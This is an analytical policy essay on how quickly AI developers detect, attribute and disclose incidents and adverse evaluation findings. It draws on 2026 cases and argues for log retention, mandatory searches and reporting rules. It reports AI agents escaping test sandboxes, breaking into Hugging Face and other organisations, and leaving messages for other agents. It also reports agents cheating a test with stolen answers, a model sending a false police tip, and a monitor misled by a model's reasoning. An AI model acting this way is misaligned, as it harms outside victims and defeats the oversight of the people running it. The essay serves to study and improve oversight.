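A deadline can shorten only the delay that comes after its starting point. In several of the incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026, most of the delay came earlier, before the developer had noticed anything. An incident can pass through five intervals:

- from the event to detection, when somebody notices that something is wrong
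- from detection to attribution, when somebody establishes that a particular model was responsible
- from attribution to notice to the people or organisations affected
- from attribution to notice to an authority
- from attribution to publication

They don't always come in this order, since a victim may go public before anyone knows which model was involved.

In a small incident in Philadelphia, discovery took much longer than reporting. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the Anthropic model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the city's police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July. It was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions prohibited logging in or entering personal data but not submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later,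 on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. It also told them it would publish an account that Friday, 9 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

Detection took 72 days, and telling the police took another 9. The police called the delay "unacceptable". A 72-hour deadline starting at detection would have brought the notice forward to 1 October, but the police would still have waited 75 days instead of 81.

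### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a campaign that ran from 9 to 13 July. *The Courtesy Regime*, in the newsletter harmoniousdiscourse, gives these dates in its summary of Hugging Face's later reconstruction. Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, early in the week of 13 July. It stopped the intrusion and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. By then Hugging Face had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose model had attacked it.

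OpenAI learned of the breach separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's own security alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's notice. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and announced its involvement on 21 July. In the week before the alert, the agents had resumed attacking OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. Faster attribution might have stopped them sooner, but Hugging Face had not identified its attacker, OpenAI wasn't watching its agents, and victims had no quick way to ask every developer whether an agent was theirs.

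In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and leave messages where other agents could read them. On 5 July, after an outage, the company opened a security incident, but the people leading the response either did not know about the messages or did not understand their significance. Testing had resumed by 8 July. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

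A deadline that starts when "the developer" becomes aware needs a rule about whose awareness counts. If one team's knowledge is enough, OpenAI was aware of a loss of containment in May. If the responsible managers have to know, a company with poor internal communication gets more time than one with good communication. In this case the distinction would not have mattered under the EU or California rules, because in May nothing had yet happened to anyone outside OpenAI. It would matter under a rule that covered near misses. A notice in early June might have led somebody to ask how the agent got out while there was still a month to act, or it might have gone unread among similar notices.

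OpenAI published its account in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack by 24 July. Outsiders therefore could not yet work out how long the breach had gone unnoticed. On 28 July OpenAI updated its original announcement (OpenAI, 2026) to add that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. Hugging Face published its 23-page report at about the same time, when OpenAI's fuller account was still weeks away, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published that account on 26 August, 37 days after attribution.

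This was much like a short notice followed by a full report, and the early notice proved valuable to a competitor.

### Intrusions found in old records

Anthropic started looking for similar incidents because of OpenAI's announcement. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three intrusions into outside organisations, the earliest from April. It told the organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. If OpenAI had said nothing until its full report was ready, Anthropic might have started its review 36 days later than it did.

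The three intrusions did limited harm. In one, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model's malicious code ran on 15 outside systems and exposed a security company's credentials. In the third, a model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that its target was real. By the time Anthropic published, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face was probably unusual in catching its intruder within days.

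Anthropic's first search missed a fourth intrusion, which happened in January and went unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic found it in August because it was gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to review, and came across a set of runs it had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, found no other case as severe, and disclosed the intrusion on 9 September.

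The September account also corrected the July one. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had treated the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. In July it had also cited the third model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism. When researchers reran that model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

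Anthropic attributes the mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly. That is a drawback of early reporting, but only part of what the company published was urgent. The victims needed to hear about the intrusions at once, but the reassuring claim that the models' alignment was probably not to blame didn't need to come out within a week. Under an asymmetric rule, the company would have waited to publish that claim until after the experiments that later overturned it.

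### Visa applications and the dates compared

Anthropic took longer to tell the government about the visa applications than about the police tip. According to Aydogan, the company told the State Department on 8 October that a model had submitted one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The notice came 130 to 160 days after the first application, depending on the day in May it was submitted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published the next day, calls the impact of this group of incidents minimal. By then, the company had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

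| Incident | Event | Detection | Attribution | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 9–13 July | Hugging Face, week of 13 July; OpenAI, 19 July | 20 July | 20 or 21 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| Three Anthropic intrusions | Earliest in April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 24 July | 27 July, with one victim still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July |
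| Fourth Anthropic intrusion | January | Anthropic, August | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, by 8 October | By 8 October | 8 October | 9 October |
| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

The table has no column for notices to authorities because regulators do not automatically publish what developers send them. The April intrusion was detected after 85 to 114 days and made public 6 days later. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's alert came 10 days after the campaign began, and OpenAI's announcement followed 2 days after that. Attribution took almost no time in Anthropic's cases because the company was reading its own models' records, but it becomes a separate problem when the victim notices first.

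### The cases against the legal deadlines

No one has shown that California's law required a report on any of these incidents. State officials found that the Hugging Face breach fell below their threshold, according to GovAI. Arnold and Llerena had expected trouble with the law's deception category, the only one that doesn't require actual harm. The agents arguably deceived OpenAI by cheating on its test with stolen answers, though they may just have used every means they could find. OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke that behaviour. But it was hard to show that a breach with little financial damage and no injuries "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

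The EU's Code of Practice fits the intrusions better. If they were serious cybersecurity breaches, its five-day limit would have expired on 25 July for OpenAI and on 29 July for Anthropic's first three cases. OpenAI notified EU authorities. harmoniousdiscourse argues that neither company was obliged to disclose anything. That seems right for California but too confident for the EU, where it is unsettled whether a breach without serious harm must be reported.

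The police tip and the visa applications would probably not have triggered either regime, because nobody suffered serious harm. Hoefer thinks the visa applications closely resemble the control incidents in the federal guidance, but that guidance is voluntary and appeared a week after Anthropic's disclosure.

If California's 15-day limit had covered the intrusions, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August and Anthropic's on 8 August. Both companies disclosed the intrusions publicly before then, so existing deadlines would have sped up their disclosures very little. A deadline is still useful against a developer that would rather not disclose an incident it has found, but such a developer would not appear in the table.

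The fourth intrusion shows that a deadline counted from discovery does not guarantee early warning. Anthropic could have met a five-day limit by finding the intrusion on 15 August and reporting it on 20 August, more than 200 days after it happened.

### When it pays not to look

A reporting deadline that starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident can also make late detection more attractive. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its old logs contain evidence of an intrusion. Searching them costs $1 million, and reporting an intrusion would cost $20 million in lawsuits and lost business. The expected cost of searching is $1 million + 0.2 × $20 million = $5 million. If the developer doesn't search, outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering any intrusion, and that discovery would cost the developer $40 million. The expected cost of not searching is 0.2 × 0.1 × $40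 million = $0.8 million.

These amounts are invented, and they leave out the benefit of finding and fixing a fault before it does more damage. Anthropic evidently thought a search was worthwhile even though no law required it. But it began searching only after a competitor's disclosure had made the danger obvious. A shorter deadline or a heavier fine for late reports would have made searching less worthwhile, because each increases what a developer stands to lose by finding an incident.

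Neglect may explain more of the delay than deliberate delay does. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those in outside partners' systems. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is poor at finding rare problems. Anthropic's first three intrusions involved 6 runs out of 141,006. A review of a random 10% of the runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and about a 0.3% chance of including a run from each of the three incidents.

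Once somebody notices an incident, the response can be quick. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another case, in which contractors used a flaw to reach Anthropic models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outside tip arrived in April 2026, and Anthropic then contained it within 90 minutes.

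### Keeping logs and searching them

Developers can only find old incidents if they still have the records. Under a rule that let developers delete test logs after 60 days, Anthropic would have lost the evidence of the police tip, which it found after 72 days. A 90-day rule would have preserved that evidence, but perhaps not the evidence of the April intrusion. Finding the January intrusion required keeping records for up to eight months, so a year would be a sensible minimum for tests and internal use. Whether to keep customers' conversations that long is a harder question, because doing so creates a privacy risk. That objection is weak for tests, where most of these incidents happened.

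The duty also has to cover testing partners. An outside company, Irregular, built the tests in which all four of Anthropic's intrusions occurred, and neither company realised the test machines could reach the internet. In a letter published by his office, Rep. Casar asked Anthropic for the second time whether anyone at either company had noticed unexpected traffic before 23 July, whether the companies had kept network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. A law could make the developer responsible for the review of its partners' logs.

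Hoefer notes that the federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, and stronger controls before testing resumes. OpenAI's experience in July supports the call for stronger controls. After the outage, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and restarted its tests before it understood what the agents had been doing, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

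Requiring developers to keep logs is of little use unless they must also read them. Software can now do most of the reading. In Anthropic's wider search, a first scan reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, about 2%, and its model Claude reviewed those. But the July review, which missed the January intrusion, would have satisfied a law that merely required "a search". Anthropic also tested a newer monitor on the records of the first three intrusions and found that it would have missed the malicious-code case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A search standard should therefore require tests with known incidents hidden among the records, so that a regulator can measure what share the search catches.

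Monitoring a test while it runs is better still, since it can prevent harm as well as reveal it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after studying the incident, so it deserves some caution. OpenAI has since adopted its own asymmetric rule, which requires much less evidence to stop a test than to continue it. When one of the most severe alerts sounds, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

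Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggest that incidents can be found and reported much faster when testers are attentive. The institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access, began the tests on 25 July, according to harmoniousdiscourse. It published its findings on 4 August, so no more than ten days passed between any incident and publication. KRDO reports that agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had advantages that a developer lacks, because it had far fewer runs to read, had no product to protect, and had recently been alerted to the risk by the events of July.

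### Starting the clock when a developer should have known

Lawmakers could instead start the reporting period when a reasonably careful developer would have discovered the incident, so a developer could no longer delay the deadline by not looking. In the earlier example, suppose that under this rule an intrusion that outsiders discover would cost the developer $200 million instead of $40 million. Not searching the logs would then cost 0.2 × 0.1 × $200 million = $4 million, which is still less than the $5 million cost of searching them. If a safe harbour also cut the cost of reporting from $20 million to $5 million, searching would cost only $2 million, and the developer would search.

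The rule is hard to apply on its own. Early signs of a breach look more obvious afterward than they did at the time, and courts could take years to decide whether OpenAI should have known in May, on 5 July or on 19 July. A developer also cannot meet a deadline that expired before it knew about the incident. If Anthropic had learned in August that it should have reported the January intrusion in February, it would already have owed a penalty and had a reason to keep quiet.

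A fixed schedule avoids much of this. Developers could have to search their test and internal logs every 30 days, and at the end of each period the law could treat them as aware of anything that a search meeting the standard would have found. If they then had five days to report, the police in Philadelphia would have heard about the false tip by 22 August at the latest, 46 days earlier than they did. A developer that had searched properly and later found an older incident by a better method would face no penalty for the delay, but one that had skipped the search would face a penalty even if the logs contained no incident.

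Monthly searches would be relatively expensive for small developers. But the duty to search would fall on companies whose agents can break into other people's systems, and the cost of searching grows with the number of runs, so it would be highest for the companies that test most.

### What other developers' silence shows

As of early August, the newsletter harmoniousdiscourse could find no comparable disclosure from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral or the major Chinese developers. It argues that this lack of disclosure is evidence of neither safety nor concealment. Anthropic's case supports this, because until 23 July it had made no such disclosure either, and its records already contained four intrusions that it didn't know about.

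A developer's silence is some evidence that it has had no incident, but how strong that evidence is depends on how likely the developer is to find and report one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer has had an intrusion. If it has, there is a 20% chance that it has found the intrusion, and if it has found it, a 50% chance that it will report it. A developer that had an intrusion would then report it only 10% of the time. If we hear nothing, we should lower our estimate that the developer has had an intrusion from 50% to 0.45/0.95, or about 47%.

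A duty to report makes silence reassuring only if developers also have a duty to search for intrusions. A law that required every developer to report the intrusions it found, but not to search harder for them, would raise the chance of disclosure to 20%. Silence would then lower the estimate only to 44%. If developers also found 90% of their intrusions, silence would lower it to 9%.

For now, ranking developers by the number of incidents they have published would mostly reward those that had searched least. Anthropic's total rose from three to four because it looked again. OpenAI and Anthropic both got bad publicity for their disclosures, although some critics thought the reports also served as advertisements. Other companies could see that publicity when deciding whether to audit their old logs. Regulators could ask the developers that have reported nothing how many test runs they have searched,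 over what period and by what method. The answers would show whether a developer had searched 100 million transcripts and found nothing, which would give the public a reason for confidence, or had not searched at all.

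## Disclosing adverse evaluation findings

In most of the 2026 incidents, the warning came after a model had reached someone else's systems. A failed safety test can give a similar warning while the developer still has time to fix the model or hold it back. That is a good reason to report adverse evaluation findings early, but a reporting rule is harder to write for them than for incidents.

A model that breaks into a company's database harms a victim and usually leaves some trace. If a model solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking test, no one has been harmed yet, and reasonable people can disagree about whether that score indicates danger. The score also depends on how well the testers draw out the model's full ability, which they call "elicitation". A model that fails a task at first may succeed with better tools, more time or fifty attempts. Developers can also choose not to run a test,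 which leaves them with no finding to report, whereas a break-in exists whether or not anybody looks for it.

### From first signal to publication

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed an adverse evaluation finding about its model Astra. Its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, reserves the level "Critical" for models with extreme hacking ability. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In early August, a few days of internal tests pointed to a large advance. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. It published that conclusion the next day, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that it gave the news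 to a reporter first. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

OpenAI then repeated its tests. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also had the model attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model soon afterwards.

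OpenAI therefore told the public 25 days before it was sure. Had it waited for certainty, the news would have come out at about the same time as the product. "We cannot rule it out" is a low evidence threshold, and here it worked as an asymmetric rule should. A less forthcoming developer could have stalled at any stage:

- First signal: a tester sees a surprising score, puts it down to a bug and tells nobody.
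- Rerun: the team repeats the test until the score falls. If a model has an even chance of crossing the danger line on each run, four reruns have a 94% chance of producing at least one reassuring result.
- Internal decision: a committee asks for more evidence or reads the threshold generously.
- Notice: the company decides that no outsider has a right to know yet.
- Publication: lawyers and security staff remove so much detail that readers cannot tell how bad the result was.

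Rerunning a test is the hardest stage to regulate, because a good tester should repeat a surprising result. A rule could let developers rerun tests freely but require them to report every run, including the first.

### What developers must disclose, and when

Neither California's law nor the EU's Code of Practice appears to have required OpenAI's announcement of 7 August, because both tie their main reports to a model's release.

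The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, and keep the full text for five years. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party and excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for a year without having to publish a transparency report on it.

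For assessments of internal use, large developers only have to send the state a summary every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose. A developer that completed a worrying assessment on 2 January could report it on 31 March, 88 days later. The public would not see that summary. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential.

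California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, and it does not require a developer to make any statement.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires developers to give the AI Office a report justifying their view that a model's risks are acceptable by the time the model goes on the market. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include new tools that make the model more capable, a near miss involving a similar model, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an update at least every six months, with some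 exceptions.

The AI Office must receive each update within five business days after it is "confirmed", which the Code defines as having the approvals that the company's own procedures require. Suppose that on Monday 7 June 2027 a researcher finds a prompting method that triples a released model's score on a biological weapons test. The developer reruns its tests, rewrites its assessment and approves the update on Friday 6 August. The update is due on Friday 13 August, 67 days after the discovery. The five-day limit covers only the last week of that period, and for the two months before it the Code requires only that the developer finish "within a reasonable amount of time".

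To avoid holding up a release, a developer may deliver a report or update up to 15 business days late, which would move the date in this example to 3 September. The AI Office must first consider the developer to be acting in good faith, and the developer must immediately send an interim report with its reasons for accepting the risk. A short notice followed by a full report works for incidents but is less suitable here. The interim report contains the developer's reassurance, and the detailed test results officials need to check it may not arrive until three weeks after the model goes on sale.

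Developers need to publish only a summary of each model report, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### What the companies' own frameworks promise

Where the law leaves a gap, a developer's safety framework could fill it with a promise to tell somebody promptly. The three largest Western developers promise different things:

| Developer | Who learns that a model has reached a threshold | When |
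|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The public, through Risk Reports, and a trust that oversees the company, through briefings | Every three to six months, with some updates in between |
| OpenAI | Readers of its model reports, and the EU's AI Office for models covered by EU law | At launch, then "as appropriate", with a check every six months |
| Google DeepMind | Government authorities, if the risk to the public is material and unmitigated | No stated deadline |

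Anthropic's schedule is the most definite. Its Risk Reports began with the February 2026 rewrite of its policy and cover all its deployed models together. According to the policy's public history (Anthropic, 2026), an April revision let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. In May, the company refined its rules for updates between reports. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) has separate sections on the reports' timing, redactions and external review.

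OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to satisfy California and the EU, sets no deadline for telling anyone that a model has reached a higher risk tier. The Google DeepMind entry comes from the September 2025 version of that company's framework, which describes sharing information with governments as an aim. OpenAI did far better in August than its framework required, but the public cannot count on a company to do so again when the finding is more embarrassing.

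Promising to act on a finding can also discourage a company from making that finding. Anthropic's older policy required expensive safeguards, or even a pause, once a model reached a higher threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic said it rewrote the policy partly because it had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher adds that Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls.

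Anthropic dealt with this by dropping its commitment to pause. A less drastic solution would be to set different thresholds for reporting and for acting. A developer might have to tell a regulator when it thought there was a 10% chance that a model was dangerous, tighten security at 30% and stop work at 70%. The first declaration would then have few consequences, so staff would have less reason to avoid it. OpenAI did something similar with Astra. It responded to its initial doubt with stricter controls and a partial pause, and the formal rating came weeks later.

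### Late and missing reports

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety commitments. The group criticizes the industry, and the companies dispute several of its conclusions, but its cases show how a report can fail to appear without anyone openly refusing to write it.

In February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on the older model, and later added that Google had run further tests confirming that the mode was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running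 on 3.1 Pro from the start. If so, users had the new model for seven days before its report appeared.

The same month, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity, which the Midas Project thought should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had not shown. But Gallagher notes that OpenAI said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability.

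*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a September complaint by the Midas Project alleging that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI's May framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets out three tiers for each category except harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. The model reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September assigned no tiers in any category. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, that its Preparedness Framework, under which it did publish results, remained the foundation of its approach, and that the May document explained how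 its practices matched the regulations.

The complaint looks weak on hacking and stronger on loss of control. OpenAI's top tier for cyber offence has almost the same definition as the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, so anyone told that Astra was Critical had in effect learned its tier. There is no equivalent for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI can reply that its May document uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and does not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. It also published some tests of whether Astra stays within its instructions. But the law requires a summary of the assessments a developer makes under its framework, along with the results. The report should therefore have summarized any loss-of-control assessment of Astra that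 OpenAI made under the May document, and if OpenAI made none, it needs to explain why its framework allowed that.

OpenAI was unusually quick to disclose one danger and, if the complaint is right, published no proper assessment of another. Regulators should check that reports are complete as well as on time, which is easier when every report must use the same headings.

### Why a low score proves little

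Reassuring claims should need stronger proof because they can leave readers wrongly confident, whereas a missing assessment leaves them uncertain. Low scores on dangerous-capability tests often don't provide that proof.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. A harmless model would get a low score 95% of the time. A dangerous model would get a low score 10% of the time on a careful test, but 60% of the time on a poor test where it had few attempts and no tools.

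| | Chance the model is dangerous after a low score | Chance the model is dangerous after a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful test | 4% | 89% |
| Poor test | 21% | 77% |

A high score on either test is alarming, because a model that does something dangerous has shown that it can. A favourable claim needs 95% confidence if publishing a false one is 20 times as bad as delaying a true one. After a low score on the careful test, the developer can be 96% sure that the model is harmless, but after a low score on the poor test, only 79% sure. A developer can therefore reasonably report a high score from a poor test straight away, while a low score means little until readers know how hard the testers tried. The main exception is contamination, which can produce a high score that doesn't reflect the model's capability.

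Poor elicitation is a problem in practice. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it considered the risk of a serious underestimate low. OpenAI's May framework treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

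Better elicitation may not help if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asked them to tell the two apart. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model has to recognise a test to exploit it, though one that recognises a test when asked may not exploit it. Repeating the test does not solve this problem, because a model that recognises it once will probably do so again.

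A clean result is least informative in tests for deception. In OpenAI's framework, a model at the second loss-of-control tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Such a model might therefore pass the tests for that tier, so a developer should expect roughly the same clean result from a safe model as from a very dangerous one.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reported results from a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. Its staff took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach and added tempting targets. The older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the figures describe test conditions. But even if Astra did not recognize that it was in a simulation, zero attempts in 100 runs would be compatible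 with a true rate of 3%, which would mean many attacks from a model that performs millions of tasks.

OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, up from 59%. At that rate, an attacker who made twenty independent attempts would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. This is not an estimate of how often real attackers succeed, because their attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals. But it shows why developers need to explain what a reassuring percentage measures when they publish it.

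Anthropic has largely stopped trying to prove that its models fall below its threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Like OpenAI's "cannot rule out", this puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If developers end up saying they cannot rule out such capabilities in any model, though, the warning will be as uninformative as any other blanket warning.

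The law treats false reassurance more leniently. California's good-faith exception might protect a developer that ran the poor test, was 79% sure and announced that it had found no dangerous ability. A stricter rule could require developers making such a claim to state how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, whether it showed signs of recognising the test and whether outsiders could check the result.

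The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while it missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet decided whether the statements were misleading, and a lawsuit like this comes long after people have relied on them.

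### The developers who test most

Requiring prompt disclosure may hurt the reputations of the most careful developers. Suppose two companies have equally safe models, and every test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A company that runs 40 tests has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, while a company that runs 5 has a 23% chance. If both must publish bad results immediately, the more careful company will probably look worse. It could improve its reputation by testing less, which would leave no evidence to find later, unlike declining to search old logs.

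This is probably the best objection to early disclosure of test results. The most direct reply is to require a minimum set of tests, so that developers can't choose to skip them. The EU's Code already requires a full assessment before release and lighter tests along the way, though developers choose when to run the lighter ones. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, suggests testing each time effective computing power doubles, after each later phase of training, and before giving the model new tools or giving more teams access to it. Effective computing power also counts improvements in training methods. A tenfold increase includes three doublings, so it would lead to at least three tests.

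Requiring frequent tests may make them worse, and worse tests produce more false reassurance. Anthropic once finished its evaluations three days after its own three-month limit because its teams were improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. For some dangers, lawmakers also have few tests to require. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's own proposal for federal regulation depends on evaluation methods that do not yet exist, including measures of loss of control.

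Confidential filing deals with a different part of the objection, because a developer with two false alarms in 40 tests need not be embarrassed if only a regulator sees the raw results. Cal OES already has a portal for confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and developers could file individual findings the same way. The regulator would need staff who can interpret them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing California's law, concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Confidentiality would also prevent outside researchers from correcting errors in the results. Developers could publish the number of tests they ran alongside the number that went badly, so that readers would know the 2 bad results came from 40 tests.

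### Reports on a fixed schedule

A fixed schedule would also make bad results less conspicuous. If a developer publishes a risk report only when it finds a problem, the report itself is a bad sign. Under a quarterly schedule, a worrying result would appear among ordinary ones, and a developer that had stopped testing would have to submit a report with visibly little in it.

METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company, because someone could steal it, staff could misuse it, or it could act on its own. A report due at release does not cover that period. It is also due when the company has the most to lose from bad news, with customers waiting and a launch date set. METR's example framework includes reports on the risks of internal use and, for the most capable models on the market, a full reassessment at least every six months. Anthropic's Risk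 Reports follow a similar schedule.

Periodic reports are slow, however. If findings arrive evenly through the year, a quarterly report delivers them after 45 days on average and 90 at worst. That delay is acceptable for a small rise in a model's ability to write persuasive text, but not for a model that may be able to break into hardened systems. A developer could send the regulator a confidential notice within five days of concluding that it cannot rule out that a model has reached one of its most serious thresholds, and report everything else on the usual schedule. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to send a notice about Astra by 11 August, even if it had postponed the release until Christmas.

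The schedule should also be hard to avoid. Under the EU's Code, a developer can skip its six-monthly update if it will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month. This exemption saves work when the developer releases the new model on time with its own report. If the launch is delayed, the old model stays in use with an outdated report, so the exemption should end once the month is over.

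## Verifying capability claims before they are published

A developer that reports a danger too early can correct the report the next week. A premature capability claim is harder to undo, because customers may already have bought the product and investors may have bought shares. A verification-first rule would therefore require an outside check of a capability claim before the developer could advertise it.

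It makes sense to apply such a rule only to specific claims that help sell something or raise money, such as a benchmark score, a comparison with human experts or a statement that a model solved a named problem. Vague claims like "our most capable model ever" can't be tested. The checker's required level of confidence would depend on how much harm a mistake would do, and the 95% threshold applies only if a false claim does 20 times as much harm as a delay. While waiting, the developer could say what it had submitted, to whom, and when it expected an answer.

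Who checks a capability claim and how long the check takes depend on the method. The strongest method is a proof that a computer can check, followed by an independent rerun on questions the developer has never seen, replication by outsiders, and an audit of the developer's own records.

### A proof checked in a day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and had no readable paper to accompany it. Volunteers had certified the proof by the next afternoon.

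The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts had vetted it there.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
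- The proof is valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did several others that different people had written in different programming languages.

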